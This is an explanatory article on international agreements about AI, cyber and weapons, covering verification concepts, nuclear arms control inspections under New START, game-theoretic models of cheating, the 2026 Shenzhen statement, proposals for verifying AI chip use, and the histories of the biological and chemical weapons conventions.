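# International agreements on AI and cybersecurity: norms, verification and states with different values

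## What states agree to, and how they check it

International agreements on AI and cybersecurity are commitments that governments make to one another about how they will build, use or restrain computer systems that can do harm across borders. Hackers working for one state can shut down another's power grid, and armed forces are building AI into weapons and command systems. The most capable states in these fields, including the United States, China and Russia, are rivals. They also disagree on basic political questions, such as how far a government may control what its citizens read and say. Rivals of this sort have made agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited parts of their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, and many of the tools that diplomats now propose for AI and cyberspace (hotlines, declarations, inspections, bans on a class of weapon) come from arms control.

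### Kinds of commitment

The weakest commitment is a unilateral statement, in which a government announces what it will do and asks for nothing in return. The government can drop such a promise as easily as it made it. In 2002, for example, the Bush administration said it would cut the American nuclear arsenal whether or not Russia cut its own (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*).

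A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, usually voluntary and without legal force. For example, one of the UN's cyber norms is that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. A state that breaks a norm may harm its reputation but faces no other penalty.

Confidence-building measures require more, because states have to take action, such as giving notice, sharing data or answering a hotline. These measures lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes them from arms control on the same basis. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which didn't require any country to give up weapons, countries on both sides of the Cold War exchanged data on their military exercises in Europe and invited observers from the other alliance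 to some of them.

The most binding kind of agreement is a treaty or protocol, which creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Legally binding agreements do not always have stricter verification than politically binding ones. The Stockholm agreement was only politically binding, yet it allowed on-site inspections and overflights. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 legally bound the United States and Russia to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but it contained no verification provisions. As Woolf points out, the two sides had not agreed on what counted as a warhead under the limit, so each decided for itself what number to declare. The limit applied only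 on the last day of 2012, so neither side could violate it before then.

### What verification consists of

Verification means the methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement. A panel of experts from sixteen governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, adopted much the same definition by consensus in a report to the United Nations (2007): states collect and analyse information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations.

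Each side first declares what it has and where, in terms the treaty defines precisely enough that a false statement can be disproved. States can check these declarations using national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and signals intelligence. They use these to observe from outside without needing permission, and would run them even without a treaty. On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit under agreed rules, require the inspected state's consent.

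Data from satellites and inspectors are usually ambiguous, so someone has to judge whether they show a violation. Specialists therefore call gathering the data "monitoring" and reserve "verification" for the judgement about compliance, which is made at the political level, according to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*. Deciding how much certainty is enough is also a political choice. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration wanted to catch militarily trivial violations as well, arguing that a Soviet Union seen to cheat at will would do political harm even where it gained no military advantage. Woolf adds that the two standards sounded much alike when officials had to defend an actual treaty before the Senate.

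The last part is a response to a suspected violation, which can range from a question in a joint commission to leaving the treaty and rearming. At this stage verification overlaps with enforcement, which means stopping or punishing the violator. Verification only produces a finding, so a state can have excellent verification and no enforcement. The UN panel held that verification deters cheating only where clear and assured consequences follow. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in settling compliance disputes often depended more on political considerations than technical ones.

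Sceptics of arms control base much of their case on the gap between detecting a violation and responding to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to call out violations because doing so would endanger negotiations, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Better sensors would not address that complaint. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, which is a separate objection about what states want.

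### Why rivals fail to agree on a limit both would like

Suppose two states, A and B, can each either hold back from building a weapon or arm. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to arm or hold back, and a higher score is a better outcome. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect the same difficulty with advanced AI. States may refuse to limit their own systems if they cannot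 trust others to do the same, because limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

Checking can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose A signs a limit and cheats, and B notices with probability *p*, early enough to arm as well. A gets 1 if B notices and 4 if B doesn't, so cheating yields 4 − 3*p* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the deal. A does better by keeping the deal once *p* exceeds one third. If undetected cheating yielded 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed seven ninths. If B notices but does nothing, A gets the full benefit of cheating whatever *p* is, which illustrates the sceptics' point about enforcement.

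Inspections can help only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, and they may not. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three reasons for negotiating, which are disarmament, stability and advantage. A state that expects to win the race might prefer it to mutual restraint. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), Weisiger therefore treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question that comes before the technical one of how they prove compliance.

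### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms limits are rare. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and trust then hardly matters. A full explanation must also account for why states so seldom allow such inspections.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. When they visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles, they also learn how the base is laid out and how one might attack it. An agreement therefore has to allow enough access to reveal cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

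The formal version has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The first will not cheat secretly as long as

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is how much more the cheating state gains from success than from being caught and punished, *k* is what the programme costs, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the state stands to lose by cheating. *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides a race or a war, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon is finished and everyone can see it or because the monitor, with detection probability τ, catches the programme first. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which is higher for more decisive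 weapons. This is why a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

Security concerns limit how much access inspectors can have. As access grows, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum access needed to verify compliance is within that limit. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

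Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three episodes, including Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The United States demanded proof that Iraq had abandoned its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The same Iraqi office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam's life. Iraq blocked visits to that office and to the presidential palaces, American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the dispute contributed to the invasion of 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, but that presumption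 was wrong in Iraq.

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories and conscripts were harder to check, because civilian planes and reservists could quickly be put to military use, and only inspectors on the ground could tell the difference. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the government feared that France would lose faith in British guarantees if it found out.

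The third episode is the Cold War. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the two sides agreed to narrower inspections at one production facility, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The treaty followed.

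The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The three cases were chosen for their variety, so they can show that the mechanism is real and occurs in very different places, but not how often it decides the outcome. Iraq also fits the theory less neatly. Inspections were dangerous to Saddam because the United States wanted him out of power, so the severity of the trade-off was itself a result of the political dispute.

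### Technology that serves both soldiers and civilians

Most of the technologies in question are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this label is too coarse to help much, because every modern arms control deal has covered something with a civilian use. They replace it with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they follow the same path of development, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs more access. Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. When integration is high, a state can safely grant less access, because an inspector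 looking at one application learns about many others. The study sorted 24 technologies into four groups, and some moved between groups over time.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: agreements resting on national intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006: no agreements |

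Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Of the 29 episodes in the data, they count 23 as strong support for their theory and none as contrary to it. That is a little too good, given that they graded the cases themselves. The missile talks show how much room for judgment such grading leaves, because two different explanations fit the outcome. Washington and Moscow failed to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe mainly credit changes in the missiles, which had moved into hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad.

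Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Telling a military system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings, and states will be reluctant to grant that because AI runs through everything else they do. They advise limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, though a state could then respond only after the damage is done. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judge that states could verify rules on AI there within a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly trusted facility that runs checks without exposing the underlying data. For AI inside weapons and other mobile devices, they too expect severe political obstacles. The disagreement is over whether engineers can build checks for data centres that limit what inspectors see, as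 the sensor at the factory exit did for missiles.

### Values and interests

States with different values can still reach agreements when their interests overlap, although people often blame failed agreements on different values. A state's values are what it considers right or legitimate, and its interests are what it stands to gain. The two can conflict. American and Soviet leaders held incompatible views of how people should live, but Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world affairs, and that both feared these challenges could lead to war between them.

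More often, values and interests are hard to separate. The numbers in a payoff table already reflect values, because how bad A thinks it would be if only B were armed depends on what A thinks of the way B governs. Inspections raise the same difficulty. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned factories to one where the government censors the news and the army owns the plants. The same inspection would be far more harmful to the second state. Its secrecy may reflect a belief about how rulers should relate to the public, and it also helps the rulers stay in power. In negotiations, both motives appear as a technical objection to a clause on access.

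The Soviet change of mind about inspections in the 1980s can be explained by a new estimate of the risks or by a shift in values. Coe and Vaynman give the first explanation: the political leadership decided that the generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. But Mikhail Gorbachev was also loosening censorship at home in those years, so a historian could cite the same change of mind as evidence that Soviet values had shifted.

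## Nuclear arms control: inspections between adversaries

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear arsenals in 1972, without allowing inspectors into either country. Under a 1987 treaty, officials from each country lived beside one of the other's missile plants. From 2011, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads from within five metres. The two governments accepted these inspections even though they distrusted each other for most of that time and their nuclear weapons were among their most closely guarded secrets.

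### From satellites to factory gates

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped missile defences, and the Interim Agreement capped offensive missiles. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Negotiators therefore needed limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to do this.

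The United States and the Soviet Union settled on national technical means, chiefly satellites, to monitor each other's missiles. In the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reprint, each party promises not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to use deliberate concealment to impede it.

A country can count an adversary's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and by 1972 one missile could carry several. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so either side could add warheads to the missiles it already had without breaking the agreement.

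The INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, brought in inspectors. Baker describes how monitoring worked at the three factories covered by this treaty and its successor, START I (1991). Thirty monitors lived near each plant and never went inside. They watched the perimeter using fence sensors or cameras. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few agreed gates, with advance notice, and the monitors measured it there and X-rayed it if necessary.

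A total ban is also easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single missile of the banned type is a violation. A state that wanted to keep or improve such missiles would have to flight-test them, and radar can track the tests. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves room for doubt. Detection did not keep the treaty in force, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

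### New START's limits and records

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the first treaty to verify the actual number on individual missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits. The table compares those limits with the last figures each government published, as reported in the American Society of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

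| | Limit | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

A missile counted as deployed while it was in or on its launcher. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, this was because neither country keeps its bombers loaded from day to day, so a literal count would have been zero. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

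Under New START, each government told the other twice a year how many warheads it had deployed in total and how many were at each missile and submarine base. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* explains that every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which it kept from production to dismantlement. The two sides also sent notifications between the data exchanges. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, their government had to notify the other within five days. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other time to watch by satellite. The Arms Control Association adds that the two sides had to report any heavy bomber's stay of more than 24 hours outside its home country.

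These records were useful even to a government that expected the other side to lie. Baker points out that if Russia reported only a national total, the United States would have to know about many bases to disprove it. Once Russia reported a figure for each base, a visit to one base could expose a false report. Identifiers made false reports even easier to detect, since a missile with an unlisted number, or one the database placed elsewhere, would be evidence of a false declaration.

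New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, and eight were for places that held only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots and repair plants. START had allowed 28, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russia had far fewer facilities by 2010, and each inspection under the new treaty covered more.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

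The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the inspection procedure in enough detail to follow one visit. The example here is a visit by American inspectors to a Russian base with missiles in silos.

A team of up to ten American inspectors landed at one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined its equipment to make sure it could do only what the inspection required. Within four hours the team leader named the base to be inspected. From an hour after that, nobody could take missiles away from the base, open a silo door, or start fitting or removing warheads. The Russians had 24 hours to bring the team to the base. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were present, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up one of their inspections.

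At the base, the Russian escorts handed over a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader chose one missile to check only after receiving the list, so the Russians had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would check.

Inspectors used a satellite-navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched from within 50 metres as the door opened and a crew removed the missile's front section. They also checked that vehicles near the silo weren't carrying other warheads. The crew took the front section to a closed room that the inspectors had already searched, and the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. Inside, out of the inspectors' sight, Russian technicians put covers over the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The treaty counted each cone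 as one warhead.

Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered cones from no more than five metres away. The covers could hide the shape of a warhead but had to leave the number of warheads clear. Inspectors saw the covers beforehand and could measure the rigid ones, which made it harder to hide two warheads under one cover. Afterwards they checked the room and under the missile's shroud for warheads the technicians might have removed.

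Missiles can also carry decoys and ballast, which the treaty did not count. If the Russians declared that an object was non-nuclear, they had to convince the inspectors, and could use a neutron detector to do so. Inspectors chose the spot on the object, took two readings and compared the average with a threshold derived from background radiation. Only the host could use a camera. The Americans learned whether the count matched the declaration, but almost nothing about how the warheads worked. This was how the treaty dealt with the trade-off between transparency and security.

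One missile per visit is a small sample, but a random one. Suppose Russia had understated the warheads on one missile in ten, spread evenly across its bases. One inspection would have a 10% chance of finding a false entry, and ten would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, ten inspections would have an 18% chance of finding one. Inspections on this scale could therefore deter cheating large enough to change the military balance, but they would probably miss a handful of extra warheads.

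By 1 February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications and 42 twice-yearly sets of data. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* had already reported 328 inspections in 2020. The two countries' combined quota was 36 inspections a year, so 328 is four more than nine years of full quotas. Inspections must therefore have continued at close to the maximum rate after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

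### Why the weapons and the rivalry suited inspection

Long-range missiles, submarines and bombers are large, and both countries kept them at a limited number of bases. The treaties made them even easier to count. START I required different types of missile to look different, and some agreements had the parties open roofs so satellites could see underneath. Vaynman and Volpe treat how easily weapons can be told apart as mainly a property of the technology, but these rules suggest that states can also agree to make them easier to distinguish.

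The arsenals were also roughly equal. Russia had fewer missiles and the United States fewer deployed warheads, but the same limits required a similar sacrifice from both. And leaders on both sides had reason to fear a war that neither could win. Baker traces serious nuclear diplomacy to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which convinced governments that they had come close to catastrophe.

### Whether verification followed political will

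A sceptic could say that inspections had little effect of their own. They began when leaders already wanted a deal and stopped when relations collapsed, even though the methods had not failed. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies doubted they could confirm Russian compliance with the unverified Moscow Treaty of 2002 once START I's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain. A clean record is also weak evidence that inspections work. Neither country is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so inspections have never been tested against the violation they were mainly designed to detect. Governments may have signed only limits they already meant to keep.

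One reply is that inspections deter false reporting. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START talks, told senators that each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies between its reports and reality, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. This is plausible, but Warner had an interest in persuading the senators, who had to approve the treaty he had helped negotiate.

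Better evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Its inspections originally focused on facilities that governments had declared. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Governments then wanted stronger checks. The agency could begin some at once, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, because its existing agreements allowed them. Others needed a new agreement with each country, and Baker found that these checks took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

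Political will probably has to come first, as the sceptic says. But the Iraqi case shows that political will achieves much more when methods and legal powers already exist, and it may not last long enough for anyone to develop them.

### The end of inspections and of the treaty

New START's limits stayed in force for almost six years after its inspections stopped, and that period gives some idea of what the inspections had contributed. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia exempted all its facilities and argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from visiting American sites. The United States denied this and, in January 2023, declared Russia in breach of the treaty.

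Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. His government complained that the United States was openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and said that circumstances had fundamentally changed since Russia signed the treaty, but it promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but it stopped sending its data that March and most of its notifications in June. The Russian complaint was partly a pretext, since Russia had already refused to admit inspectors. It also reflected a real difficulty, because a state at war has more to lose from showing its bases to a government that is arming its enemy.

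According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials had high confidence, even without Russian data or inspections, that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the cap, and may have exceeded it by a small number during parts of the year. Satellites could not show whether it had. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty either, and it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security. In the short run, the loss of inspections reduced the precision of American estimates more than it reduced American safety. A longer gap would presumably do more harm, as the last declared figures go out of date.

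In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. The next day the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for new talks soon, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

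### China's refusal

Donald Trump wanted any new treaty to include China. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. At a UN disarmament meeting in Geneva, an American official complained that China's arsenal was subject to no limits or transparency, and accused the country of secret nuclear tests.

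China's ambassador, Shen Jian, denied the tests and said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States or Russia. He accused Washington of exaggerating China's build-up to avoid its own responsibility to disarm. China has traditionally held that the two larger nuclear powers must make deep cuts first. It held talks on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 but declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

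The difference in arsenal size is both a serious obstacle and a convenient excuse. An equal limit of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because revealing the locations of a few hundred weapons gives an attacker a shorter list of targets than revealing the locations of thousands. China's reasons are therefore mostly about its position in the rivalry, and a democratic China with 600 warheads might well give the same ones.

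### The Shenzhen statement of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit. In a joint statement, they committed to strategic stability and repeated the 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

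Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. The statement also doesn't revive New START's data exchanges or inspections. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that it is weaker than a January 2022 declaration by five nuclear powers, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Those five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. No negotiations had begun when he wrote in December.

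There was one possible sign that China's position was shifting. In remarks released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual prohibition of nuclear weapons but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building more. An omission and a second-hand remark are weak evidence of a new policy, but they suggest that the argument has moved towards the number of weapons each side holds.

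### How far the nuclear analogy helps with AI

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, asks whether governments could check compliance with AI rules in the same way. Baker considers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, and imagines chips with a built-in mechanism, such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the chips and their logs were intact.

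A system for inspecting data centres would have to overcome fears that inspectors would expose secrets, the cost of inspections and the lack of legal precedent. Baker finds that nuclear agreements managed comparable problems. Almost every country told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. By a rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was around $150 million in 2022. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, so governments could make up for the lack of precedent by starting with limited checks and designing them to expand.

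Baker's optimism depends on two preparations: building such an expandable system early, and developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. The second is harder because it requires inventing a digital equivalent of the warhead cover. Covers worked under New START because the treaty limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could count them while they were covered. Inspectors might count chips in much the same way. But a rule on what developers may train concerns the computation inside the chips, and a cover that hides the computation could also hide a violation.

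Baker also cites a nuclear system that coped with each obstacle, but no single system coped with all of them. The IAEA enters many civilian plants, while New START's inspectors entered a few military bases. A data centre could hold commercial and military secrets in the same racks. Baker acknowledges that governments may be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a lower priority, and leaves aside other reasons why negotiations might fail.

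*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. These works often point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead its development and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Once someone releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, which has no direct parallel with nuclear weapons.

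Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences because it supplies concepts, warns against past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but if even a failed parallel counts as a useful lesson, almost nothing could show that the analogy is bad. The analogy can also be a good source of ideas without providing much evidence that an AI treaty would work.

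Hatz cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, as one warning. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

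## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspections, one with

The skills and equipment that make vaccines, medicines and pesticides can also make weapons, and two treaties ban such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has international inspectors with the legal power to go almost anywhere at short notice. Nearly every country has joined both, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Because the two treaties cover much the same countries, with the same range of values, comparing them helps to show how far verification depends on the technology.

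### A ban that relied on trust

The BWC bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto an investigation.

Negotiators left out inspections for several reasons. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory, as it did in the nuclear talks of the same years. Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and didn't think cheating would matter much. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, because his advisers saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and depend on the wind.

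Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

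The proof came mainly from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw far more equipment than any peaceful purpose required, though their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. That year the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk, where they mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

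The 1991 visits suggest that inspectors can recognise a large weapons programme if someone tells them where to look. They also show how long a government can keep explaining away what visitors find. A later agreement on reciprocal visits broke down in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1995 members of the BWC began negotiating a legally binding protocol to check compliance. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Arms Control Wonk (2005) lists its main elements as declarations of relevant facilities, visits to check the declarations, and investigations of suspected violations. A new international body would have carried out these measures, according to the Arms Control Association. The protocol was meant to make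 any government considering a secret programme less confident of hiding it.

The routine visits would have been only mildly intrusive. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors could not have taken samples, and the host could have controlled where they went and removed some information from the final report.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued that almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Governments would declare an almost random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared ones, mostly in countries unlikely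 to cheat.

Suppose a country has 10,000 capable sites, declares 200 and receives ten visits a year. A cheating government would use one of the 9,800 undeclared sites, which routine visits would never reach. Even a site picked at random would have only a one in a thousand chance of a visit that year. Mahley said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

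The United States also wanted to protect its secrets. It had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and a full account of that work could help an attacker evade the defences. Companies worried that even the layout of a production line would be useful to a competitor. Firms could refuse to show inspectors such details, but Mahley argued that refusing would itself raise suspicion. Washington saw no workable level of access that would provide both enough transparency and enough security.

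*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just endorsed the protocol text as the basis for a final deal. Pearson, Dando and Sims answered that nobody had offered the protocol as a complete solution. The protocol would have obliged members to make biological weapons work a crime and given them ways to follow up on gaps and oddities in each other's declarations. They also noted that the United States accused other members of cheating without using the procedures it already had. Cuba had used those procedures in 1997 to call a formal meeting about its allegations against the United States.

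American officials said the protocol would protect violators by certifying them as compliant. Pearson and colleagues replied that violators probably wouldn't join, because membership would raise their risk of exposure. This answers the officials' objection, but it also implies that the protocol would have had little direct effect on the worst offenders. The case for the protocol was strongest for states that were undecided about starting a programme or would have been embarrassed to stay out.

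Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that the United States had built a facility for producing biological agents and a model of a biological bomb, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax. American officials described the projects as defensive work, which the BWC allows. But American inspectors would hardly have accepted that explanation for a model bomb in an Iranian laboratory.

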